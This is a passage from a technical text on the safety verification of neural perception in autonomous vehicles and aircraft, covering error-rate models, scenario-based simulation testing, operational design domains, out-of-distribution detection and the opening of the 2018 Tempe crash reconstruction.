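Instead of relying on scores, engineers can measure a network's error rates in each true state and put those into the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three, then counted how the network classified 11,108 images. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

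| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities used in the Markov chain. When the aircraft was heading left, the network's output was "left" 95.7% of the time. Dividing by the column total instead gives the reverse probability. Of the 4,360 "left" outputs, only 2,010, or 46%, occurred when the aircraft was heading left.

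Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. They used PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 m from the taxiway's centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model depends on the number of possible outputs, not the size of the network.

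Because the table lists a zero for one error, the model treats that error as impossible. But with no such errors in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final result, to allow for the limited number of images. However, these calculations left out every error that never occurred in the data, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

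Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and flags images where a large error is likely. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the guard. When an image fails, the system takes another, and in their published model it aborts after ten failures in a row. They report that the probability of aborting is very small. If the ten images are independent, it is 0.179¹⁰ at each decision, or about 3 in 100 million. But if images fail because of low sun, which doesn't change between images, the probability could be as high as 18%. The researchers state the independence assumption explicitly and describe relaxing it as important future work.

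### Lighting that lasts

Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet was much less accurate in dark images than in bright ones. To remove this one source of dependence between errors, they build a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. They treat 20 steps in one condition as a unit, called a scenario. For each scenario, they compute the probability of an error from every starting state and the probability of ending in every other state. They can then join scenarios without analysing the whole sequence again.

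In one of their small examples, a system has two ordinary states. A scenario that begins in the first state ends in an error with probability 0.2, stays in the first state with probability 0.6, and moves to the second with probability 0.2. From the second state, the probability of an error is 0.1. The probability of an error over two consecutive scenarios, starting in the first state, is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

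The next table gives their results for TaxiNet over two scenarios. Each result is the worst case over all starting conditions in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. For the last row, the lighting at each step is independent of earlier steps, and the probabilities of bright and dark match their shares of the images in the dataset.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
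|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Mixed at every step | 0.307 |

The mixed figure is about ten times the true figure for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and just over half the true figure for one that taxis only in the dark.

Some errors matter much less than others. In the dark, when the aircraft was slightly left of the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct estimate for 125 images. For another 765, it estimated that the aircraft was on the line and heading left. The controller that Păsăreanu and colleagues published turns right in both cases, so this mistake would do no harm. Model checking accounts for this, whereas an accuracy figure counts every error equally.

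Watson and colleagues also bound the probability of error when lighting changes in an unpredictable order. Suppose every scenario that starts from a distribution meeting some condition has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends in a distribution that meets the same condition. Then the probability of an error over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. For ε = 0.01 and ten scenarios, this is 9.6%. The bound can be well above the true probability. It also doesn't cover causes of error that persist within a scenario, such as a dirty lens, because the model still treats the images in each lighting condition as independent.

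### Choosing a controller from measured errors

Calinescu and colleagues use error rates to design the controller itself, with a method called DeepDECS. In their main example, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. A network predicts whether they will collide, and the controller decides whether to wait or drive on. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9, and the journey should also be quick.

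DeepDECS sorts the network's outputs into groups and measures the error rates in each group. It can sort them by whether the score, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8, or by whether the input has a local robustness certificate. The controller can then drive on more readily when the output comes from a reliable group. With a single check there are four probabilities to choose, one for each combination of prediction and check result. Trying eleven values for each gives 14,641 controllers, which PRISM can evaluate one by one.

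Using both checks gave the best trade-offs between safety and travel time, and using neither gave the worst. Controllers designed as if the network were always right did not perform as expected. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. If a check is always wrong, this shows up in the measured error rates, and the controller can do the opposite of what the check suggests. The method doesn't require calibrated scores because it uses the score only to sort outputs.

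Their data also show that treating the score as a probability would be misleading. Of 3,568 collision predictions with scores of at least 0.8, only 2,302, or 65%, were correct. A likely reason is that they collected equal numbers of collisions and non-collisions for training, but collisions make up only 11% of the test data behind these figures. If the test data had also contained equal numbers, 93% of predictions with these scores would have been correct. At the 25% collision rate that their Markov model assumes, 82% would have been correct.

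The paper's worked example contains a conditioning error. The model needs the probability that the network predicts a collision *and* passes the check, given that the robots are on a collision course. This is 2,302 out of 5,621, or 41%. The example divides by only the 2,482 cases that passed the check and gets 93%, so the probabilities for each state add up to 2 instead of 1. The paper's general formula is correct, so the error may affect only the example.

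### When conditions change

All these methods assume that the test data represent the conditions in which the system will work. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, describe a case where this assumption fails. They trained a similar network on data from one very small region of the possible situations. It recognised 95% of collision courses in the original data but only 8% in new data. With the new error rates, the modelled probability of avoiding a collision fell from 93.5% to 78.8%.

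In one simulation, the network was right 68.6% of the time and the robot avoided collisions 78.6% of the time. Replacing the network with random guesses lowered accuracy to 50.1% but raised the collision-avoidance rate to 81.2%, presumably because guessing missed fewer of the real collision courses. Retraining the network during operation and choosing a new controller raised the collision-avoidance rate to 90.5%, but this requires a monitor that detects afterwards which predictions were wrong.

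*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) treats safety within the model and the model's validity in a new environment as separate questions. It uses an interval Markov decision process, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single value, and the model checker computes the result for the worst values in these ranges. The ranges bound how often each output occurs, whereas conformal prediction, as in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), bounds the size of an error.

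For the car, suppose the detector misses 5 of 100 test obstacles. The 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the true miss rate is then 1.6% to 11.3%. The worst case for three independent misses is 0.113³, or about 0.0014, eleven times the earlier figure of 0.000125. With 100 misses in 2,000, the upper limit would be about 6% and the worst case about 0.0002. These intervals would cover dependent misses only if the probability of a miss *after a miss* also lay inside them, but that probability is 1 if misses persist.

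To assess validity, Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and compute a probability distribution over the detector's true error rates there. Validity is the share of that distribution inside the model's ranges. Assuming all miss rates were equally likely beforehand, if the car's detector misses 3 of 50 obstacles in a new city, the probability that its true miss rate there is between 1.6% and 11.3% is about 0.83. If it misses 20 of 50, the probability is almost zero. The model is valid in the new environment with probability 1 − γ, and if it is valid, the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. The two probabilities are kept separate because multiplying them would hide whether a low result came from a risky system or a doubtful model.

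Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. In four simulated test sets with unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded, so the guarantee was cautious. Validity in these sets was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, success rates fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and validity was zero.

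The separation is clear, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which are the hardest to detect and whose effect on the guarantee was uncertain. The validity figures are also medians over the model's states, so validity could be much lower in up to half of them. The theorem behind the guarantee applies to the most cautious version of the method, but they chose the median because the lowest value was too sensitive to states with little data. In a second test, with the mountain car and camera images, they report a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991, but in the two starting states they name for it, the car is already close to the goal and moving fast towards it.

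### When a score can serve as a probability

For a collision model like the ones above, engineers rarely need to treat the score as a probability. They can choose a threshold, measure how often the detector misses an obstacle that is present and how often it reports one when the road is clear, and use those rates in the model. But a planner that must decide during the drive whether to slow down for a possible obstacle needs the probability that one is there, given the image. The score can provide that probability if it is calibrated for the current conditions and for how often obstacles occur on that road.

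To test this, engineers can draw a separate reliability diagram for each condition that might matter, such as night, rain or long distance. The diagrams for day and night would show the error in the detector that always gives a score of 0.90. Obstacles should appear in the recordings as often as they do on the road, or the engineers should adjust the scores for the difference. Rare kinds of obstacle need their own diagrams, since a few mattresses hardly affect an average over thousands of vehicles.

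If the planner combines several images, the engineers also have to test whether errors are independent. In 1,000 recorded approaches with a miss rate of 5%, about 50 will start with a miss. If misses are independent, only two or three of those 50 should have a second miss in the next image. If 40 do, the probability of three misses in a row is closer to 0.032 than to the 0.000125 calculated by assuming independence. Confirming the lower figure directly, with 95% confidence, would require about 24,000 approaches with no run of three misses.

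## Testing perception with scenario languages

Recording 24,000 approaches to stalled vehicles on real roads would take a very long time, and hardly any of the recordings would include a mattress. Engineers therefore do much of their testing in simulators, where they can run as many approaches as their computers can render.

Simulators also let engineers check a symbol exactly. With road recordings, they depend on annotators, who may overlook a transparent barrier. A simulator builds each scene from a description, such as "a lorry 10 m long, centred 36 m ahead of the centre of the car". If the car is 4 m long, the gap between them is 36 − 5 − 2 = 29 m, so there is an obstacle within 30 m, whatever the picture looks like. This condition is easy to define from positions and sizes, but not from pixels, so the engineers can compare the symbol with its intended meaning in every simulated image.

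A semantic feature space describes scenes by meaningful parameters, such as positions and weather, instead of pixels. It is much smaller than the space of images. A colour image of 1,248 × 384 pixels contains about 1.4 million values, while ten numbers may be enough to describe the scene. Small changes in the scene also produce small changes in the description. When a lorry comes half a metre closer, many pixels change, but only one number in the description does.

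### A short program for the braking car

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for such descriptions. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run of the program draws one scene from it. A program for the braking car could consist of five statements:

- Place the car with the camera at a random point on the road, facing the way the traffic goes.
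- Place a lorry in the same lane, with its centre 15 to 60 m ahead, all distances being equally likely.
- Turn the lorry by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the lane.
- Choose the time of day and the weather at random.
- Require the lorry to be in the camera's view.

Scenic samples anything the program leaves open, such as the lorry's colour, from default distributions. It generates scenes until one meets all the requirements, including built-in ones such as objects not overlapping. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, this took at most a few hundred attempts. A simulator then renders the scene. Unlike the formal camera models described earlier, the renderer is not part of a proof.

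### Steering the search towards failures

Most random scenes are easy, so much of a random test covers lorries that any detector would find. Falsification is a systematic search for a case that violates a specification. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that runs this search as a loop. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, the simulator renders the scene, and the perception module and planner drive the car through it. A monitor then scores the run against a specification in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that involve time, such as "at every moment, if an obstacle is in the lane within 30 m, the symbol is true". The sampler can use the score to choose the next scene.

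The score that guides the sampler must measure how close a run came to failing. A suitable score for the car is the distance at which the symbol turns true, minus 30 m. Suppose the detector reports a white lorry at 48 m and a grey one at 36 m, which gives scores of 18 and 6. The sampler then tries more grey lorries, and in fog it finds one that the detector reports only at 27 m. The score is −3, so the perception assumption is false. The car hits the lorry at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 19.5) = √30, or about 5.5 m/s.

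Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote scores for 19 driving rules in *ScenicRules* and found that the obvious score can be a poor one. For the rule that a car must stay on the drivable area, they first measured how much of the car was outside it. That measure stops growing once the whole car is outside, so they added a term for the car's distance from the drivable area. The braking car's score has the same weakness, because it is −30 for every obstacle that the detector never reports.

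Dreossi and colleagues write specifications for the whole system, because perception components rarely have specifications of their own. But a search for collisions can miss errors in the symbol. At 10 m/s the car needs 5 + 10 = 15 m to stop, so it does not collide if the symbol turns true at 20 m. The perception assumption is still false in that scene, and the same detector might cause a crash at 15 m/s.

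In one of their examples, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes at 15 m. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

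### The first experiments on car detection

The original Scenic experiments are dated because they used an early detector, squeezeDet, and images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but they still show what a scenario language can reveal. Fremont and colleagues trained the detector on 4,000 images of one to four cars, then wrote programs for specific conditions and tested it on new images generated from each program. Precision is the share of reported cars that were in the images, and recall is the share of cars in the images that the detector reported.

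| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The detector's precision fell by 10 percentage points on rainy nights, and Fremont and colleagues concluded that the detector performs worse in those conditions. But its recall was about the same as in the general test, and the proof about the braking car depends on missed detections, which recall measures. For the braking car, then, rain and darkness mainly caused unnecessary braking.

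They also used Scenic to improve the training data. A detector trained on 5,000 images from an existing synthetic dataset had a precision of 62.8% on pictures in which one car partly hid another. Replacing 5% of the training images with such pictures raised this to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and did not lower precision on the original kind of image. Recall on the overlapping cars rose only from 65.7% to 67.3%, so the detector still missed about a third of them.

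In a third experiment, they started from one picture in which the detector had reported a single car as three. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was 33% on the original picture. It rose to 80% when they varied the car's model and colour, but only to 51% when they varied the background. Further variations suggested that the detector had trouble with cars close to the camera. When they replaced 10% of the training images with close-up views, precision on the general test rose from 82.9% to 87.4%. Recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%, which means the detector missed about 11 more cars in every 1,000. This fall could be chance, but if it is real, the retrained detector is slightly worse for the planner's proof.

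### Objects that the camera cannot see

Early versions of Scenic treated an object as visible if it was near enough and at the right angle, even if a building stood in the way, so people had to remove wrongly labelled images by hand. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that replaces this rule with ray tracing, which follows straight lines from the camera to see whether they reach the object. The new version also uses the exact shapes of objects instead of boxes, so a program can put a pallet under a parked trailer without Scenic rejecting the scene as a collision.

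Its requirements can describe how a scene develops over time. Vin and colleagues used such requirements to generate image sequences in which buildings hide a crossing car until it is less than 75 m away. They wanted sequences that give a perception module little time to react to the car.

If the braking car's symbol is false when a lorry is 28 m ahead, ray tracing can show why. If the lorry is in view, the network has missed it. If a van hides the lorry on a bend, no network could have detected it from that image, so more training will not help. The perception assumption is false in both cases, but the remedy for the hidden lorry is to drive more slowly. A car that can see only 20 m of its lane has to stay below about 11.8 m/s, where its stopping distance of 0.5 × 11.8 + 11.8²/10 is just under 20 m.

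### What a search leaves out

Ten features with ten possible values each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, scenes. At one scene per second, running them all would take more than 300 years. Features such as distance are continuous, so even this grid would leave some values untested.

A search that finds no failure therefore proves nothing about the scenes it did not try. Even if 3,000 scenes drawn at random contain no failure, the failure rate could be 0.1%, which is ten million of the ten billion scenes. This estimate doesn't work for a sampler that learns from earlier scores, because its scenes are not independent. Such a sampler is good at finding failures when scores fall gradually as scenes get closer to them. If the detector works well with every colour except one shade of orange, the scores for the other colours don't help the sampler find that shade.

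The search can also vary only the features that somebody thought to name. It found the problem with the orange vehicle because colour was one of them. In the first Scenic experiments, the detector's test objects came from 13 car models, so no search of those scenes could have found that it misses mattresses. Engineers can add a mattress to the library in an afternoon once they think of it.

### Does the same failure happen on the road?

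When a detector fails in simulation, the simulator may be at fault. If the renderer makes grey paint and fog look too similar, the detector may miss a lorry that it would find on the road. The detector may also find a simulated lorry because its edges are unnaturally sharp, but miss a real one.

The most direct way to check whether a failure is real is to rebuild the scene with real objects on a test track. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) cite track tests that Daniel Fremont and others published in 2020 as an example, but consider the approach too labour-intensive to use on a large scale. The number of scenes matters because even if ten rebuilt failures all happened again, this would show with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such failures are real.

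Kim and colleagues propose searching existing recordings instead. Their method takes a Scenic program and a collection of labelled videos, and returns the videos that match the program. Engineers can then run the detector on these real images to see whether it fails there too. If no video matches, the collection does not contain the scenario.

One of their programs describes a car that follows its lane and changes lanes to avoid a stationary car 1 to 15 m ahead. The method translates each road user's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions and the conditions for switching between them. It then tries every way of pairing the objects in the program with those in the video, and checks whether the state machines allow the labelled actions over a long enough period. Kim and colleagues prove that the method finds a match exactly when the labels contain one.

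In a test on 20 videos, five for each of four scenarios, the method was right about 16. Two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were right about 12 and 9, though they also had to point out the objects in the images. The method's four mistakes came from wrong labels. In one video, a car was labeled as switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was only turning left. The running time grows very quickly with the number of objects. With eight objects, there can be 40,320 pairings, and the search did not finish within the ten-second limit.

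This experiment tested whether the method finds the right videos. Kim and colleagues did not check whether any simulated failure recurred in them. The labels also limit what engineers can search for. To find cones in front of an orange vehicle, they would need labels for colour as well as position and type. If the annotators never marked transparent barriers, no search of the labels will find them.

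### The right output from the wrong evidence

A detector may give the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy but rely on different parts of the image. Suppose a renderer draws a sharp shadow under every vehicle, and the detector uses that shadow to find simulated lorries. The detector also finds real lorries on a sunny road, so the outputs agree. If the renderer still drew the shadow under cloud, simulated tests in those conditions would be misleading, because real lorries under cloud have no such shadow.

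In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) look for such differences using 2,126 pairs of images. Each pair contains a frame from KITTI, a collection of real driving videos, and the matching frame from Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy with the same camera path. They examine three networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, a program searches for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output towards a chosen value. They treat the pixels that change most as the evidence for the output. Another network labels the parts of the scene so that they can add up the evidence for road, sky, buildings and so on.

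In the synthetic images, walls and sky had more influence on both the steering and the lane-line networks, while traffic signs had less. An engineer could use this to look for faults in how the simulator draws the sky. The steering results are doubtful, however, because in a check of 50 runs, the median run ended 0.40 from its target output, compared with a tolerance of 0.08. The altered pixels therefore may not show what the steering network relies on.

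*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, uses the same three networks and synthetic images from ten generators. Of 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) combined a convincing image and similar output with a large shift in the evidence. Chance would produce about 389 (13.5%) if the shift were unrelated to the other two conditions. "Large" is relative to the other cases in the study, so the count doesn't show how many shifts would matter on a road. The more useful finding is that agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement between evidence, with rank correlations of 0.22, −0.14 and −0.09 for the three networks.

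To test whether their measure detects a change in the evidence a network uses, they trained two copies of the steering network. One copy learned to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and the other had to use the road. On 60 new images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The measure put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance for the copy that read it, and 0.7 times as much for the copy that used the road. This is good evidence that, at least for steering, the measure can identify a network that gets the right output from the wrong evidence. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

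The measure is less reliable for ranking simulators. A different method for finding the evidence gave similar results for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but very different ones for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). Training the generators to preserve the evidence brought no significant improvement. Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as a reason to distrust a simulated test, but not treating a match as proof of safety. None of the three networks detects obstacles, so the method has not yet been tried on a symbol like "obstacle_ahead".

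### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

Some newer simulators are networks trained on driving videos to predict what the camera will see next, given the car's actions. They can produce realistic scenes without anyone modelling every object by hand. But Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that engineers validate an ordinary simulator against physics and recorded data, whereas a learned one generates futures that have no recording to compare against.

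Human drivers seldom hold their speed until 33 m from an obstacle, so the training videos, like the recordings used for conformal bounds, contain few examples of this. A planner that does so takes the simulator outside its training data. The generated lorry might then shrink, drift aside or disappear, and the test would record a safe run.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, adapted from the accreditation of conventional simulators and from road-vehicle safety standards. A simulator must pass each level before moving to the next.

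| Level | What developers must show | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The videos are coherent and stable | The lorry keeps its shape |
| L1 | Different actions produce suitably different videos | The lorry grows more slowly if the car brakes |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses other inputs | Stopping distances are right on dry roads for five seconds |
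| L3 | Developers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the system under test | A crash because the lorry jumped forward counts against the simulator |
| L4 | Simulated results predict real ones within the stated conditions | Planners that stop in the simulator also stop on a track |

A simulated result would count as evidence of safety only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better-looking videos followed the car's actions less well. This shows that realistic pictures do not guarantee realistic reactions, though two simulators are too few to establish a general pattern. The levels are a proposal, and the researchers have not yet tested whether they are sufficient or in the right order. L2 requires stating a simulator's limits and detecting inputs outside them, but the researchers say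 no general method exists for doing this.

Even a simulator that passed L4 could lack the exact truth values that make a semantic feature space useful. A generated video may not come with a list of objects and their positions. Without that list, a person or another network has to judge from the video whether a lorry is within 30 m, and may make the same mistakes as the detector under test.

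## Operational design domains and road accidents

Nobody can test a detector in every possible scene, so developers state the conditions for which they designed an automated system and rely on it only under those conditions, which are called its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in a vocabulary of automated driving, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition comes from SAE J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. An ODD can restrict the weather, the place and the time of day, and it can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

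The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts these conditions into three classes. Scenery consists of fixed things, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather, particles in the air, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the automated vehicle and other road users.

The standard also separates the ODD, which specifies the system, from the target operational domain, which describes where the system will work. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can occur in the target domain. Developers therefore have to define the ODD's boundary objectively and give the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses it.

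### A narrower perception assumption

An ODD weakens the perception assumption for the braking car, which makes it easier to satisfy. The assumption is now that if conditions are inside the domain and an obstacle is in the lane within 30 m, then "obstacle_ahead" is true. The symbol's intended meaning stays the same, but the designers claim only that the symbol matches this meaning inside the domain. Harnad similarly required a category's features to separate its members only from the alternatives at hand, and a domain without snow removes snowdrifts from those alternatives.

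Excluding every scene in which the detector fails would make the new assumption true by definition, but nobody on the road could then tell whether a particular drive was covered. A useful domain has to consist of conditions that somebody can check without already knowing what is in the lane, such as the absence of snow. The absence of mattresses would not qualify, because checking it requires a detector that can recognize mattresses.

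### Writing the domain for "obstacle_ahead"

The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), uses the same three classes and lists the conditions under each. A first attempt at such a list for the braking car might look like this.

| Class | Permitted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped asphalt roads with at least 30 m of the lane in view | No detector can find an obstacle hidden by a bend |
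| Environmental conditions | Daylight, light rain, no fog or snow | The makers tested the detector in these conditions |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 15 m/s on dry roads and 12 m/s on wet ones; all road users, parked vehicles and debris | The car can stop within 30 m |

The lower speed keeps the theorem's distance valid on a wet road. If braking falls from 5 to 3 m/s², a car at 12 m/s needs 0.5 × 12 + 12²/(2 × 3) = 6 + 24 = 30 m. Khastgir gives a similar conditional limit, 70 mph without rain and 40 mph with it. The braking car's limit has to depend on the road surface as well as the rain, because a road stays wet after the rain stops.

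Debris has no obvious place in the taxonomy. Khastgir divides dynamic elements into the automated vehicle and traffic, which includes parked vehicles and animals. Contamination of the road surface might include leaves, oil, mud or rocks. A mattress fits none of these very well, though the specification lets developers add entries. A developer who fills in only the standard list may never decide whether the detector has to find mattresses.

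Broad entries cause the opposite problem. Under Khastgir's rules, a developer who permits a general condition has to comply with everything listed under it, so a domain that permits "rainfall" without a limit permits a cloudburst of more than 100 mm per hour.

People can also introduce errors when they turn a description into numbers. One of Khastgir's sample domains allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which is 2 mm. This was presumably meant to allow a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 m. A person would notice the mistake, but a program that enforced the text as written would reject every road curve.

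### "Light rain" for people and for networks

Many ODD definitions use terms that suit a human driver. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for motorways in slow traffic and "fair weather conditions". Numerical limits are clearer, but they may still leave out conditions that affect a neural network.

Khastgir suggests classifying rain below 2.5 mm per hour as light. This rate is an average over a period and area that the developer has to state, and he warns that the rain at the vehicle can briefly be much heavier. If it rains at 20 mm per hour for six seconds and not at all for the rest of a minute, the average is 2 mm per hour, so the whole minute counts as light rain. But a car travelling at 12 m/s covers 72 m during the burst, more than twice its braking distance.

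Khastgir notes that the water's effect on a vehicle's systems can depend on the size of the drops, so the amount of water may not be what matters most either. Suppose tests of the car's detector give these invented miss rates.

| Conditions | Inside the domain? | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Light rain, overcast | Yes | 0.5% |
| Light rain, low sun reflected by the road | Yes | 20% |
| Moderate rain, overcast | No | 1% |

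The boundary at 2.5 mm per hour admits the worst of the three conditions and excludes one in which the detector works fairly well.

Snow and fog raise a similar difficulty. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see, and classes it as light when visibility is more than 1 km. He points out that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A limit set this way may be reasonable for a camera but wrong for a radar.

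Designers can instead base the boundary on measured accuracy, as Li and colleagues did for lighting with their landing aircraft. For the car, designers would add a rule about the sun's height and direction when the road is wet. A passenger would find this rule less convenient to read than "light rain".

### How a car learns that it has left its domain

The University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle detects when its defined operating conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Under Khastgir's specification, the vehicle can do this through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, or it can continue in a restricted mode. ISO's standard does not cover monitoring requirements.

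Monitoring the domain can be circular. If the domain excludes fog and the car has only a camera, another network has to produce the symbol "fog" from the same images. That symbol needs its own perception assumption, and the fog that hides a lorry may also cause the fog detector to fail. Suppose the obstacle detector and the fog detector each fail in 10% of approaches in fog. Both fail in 1% of these approaches if the failures are independent, but in 10% if the same images cause both failures, in which case the monitor adds no protection.

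Even a reliable monitor takes time to detect a change in conditions. If the car enters a fog bank at 15 m/s and the monitor takes two seconds to confirm the fog, the car travels 30 m before it begins to brake and another 22.5 m while braking hard. Designers therefore need to make the car start the manoeuvre before it reaches the boundary, or ensure that the detector still works for some distance beyond it.

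Sensors that work differently from the camera can avoid this circularity for some conditions. A rain sensor on the windscreen can detect rain without image recognition. A map can show whether the car is on a permitted road, provided that the car's position is known. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from its investigation of a fatal crash in 2018, describes a test car whose software enforced only the route limits of its domain. The software would not start outside a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge whether the weather was acceptable.

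Weather services can report rain or fog before the car reaches it. But each report may describe an area kilometres wide, while rain can vary over tens of metres and within seconds, so Khastgir advises developers to interpret such reports with care. They are probably more useful for deciding whether to begin a journey than whether the next 30 m are inside the domain.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

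Maps and rain sensors cannot detect a mattress on the road. For conditions that nobody listed, developers can use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which learns what familiar images are like and flags those that seem to come from a different source. The detector doesn't need a list of possible surprises, but without one, guarantees are hard to obtain.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues study a system that trains only on familiar data and is then given a mix of familiar and unfamiliar data in an unknown proportion. They call detection learnable in a class of situations if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds throughout the class. They prove that detection is not learnable in the class of all possible situations, for any set of classifiers that offers a real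 choice between accepting and rejecting data.

Familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose an empty foggy road and a foggy road with a grey mattress produce the same image, and the training set contained only empty roads. If a share α of these images contain a mattress, a detector that accepts them is wrong about a share α of them, and one that rejects them is wrong about 1 − α. The best detector accepts them when α is 0.1 and rejects them when α is 0.9, so it is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. But images of empty roads carry no information about α, however many there are, so the training algorithm has to treat both cases alike. If it always accepts, it is wrong 90% of the time in the second case. If it chooses at random, it is wrong half the time in both.

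Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. With fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all situations without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so success is possible in principle. But learnability concerns performance as the training set grows without limit, and no practical training set comes near the number of possible images.

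Detection is learnable in some narrower cases, such as far-OOD, where unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A mattress on an ordinary road is unfamiliar content, but the rest of the picture looks normal, so this result doesn't obviously cover it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Changing the definition of success removes only some of these limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers a weaker, non-uniform kind of learnability. Several negative results become positive under this definition, but detection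 can still be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap.

Experiments show a similar contrast between easy and hard cases. In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark released in 2023, a leading method called ASH detected photographs very unlike its training classes with an AUC of about 96%, and photographs that resembled those classes with an AUC of about 78%. Guessing gives 50%. Newer methods may do better, and the benchmark used single photographs of objects, not driving scenes.

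A car also needs a very low rate of false alarms. If an OOD detector flags 5% of familiar images and the camera takes 30 images a second, the detector raises 1.5 false alarms per second. If every flag stopped the car, limiting false stops to one per hour would require a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 108,000 images. Requiring several flags in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real mattress.

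### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
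|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
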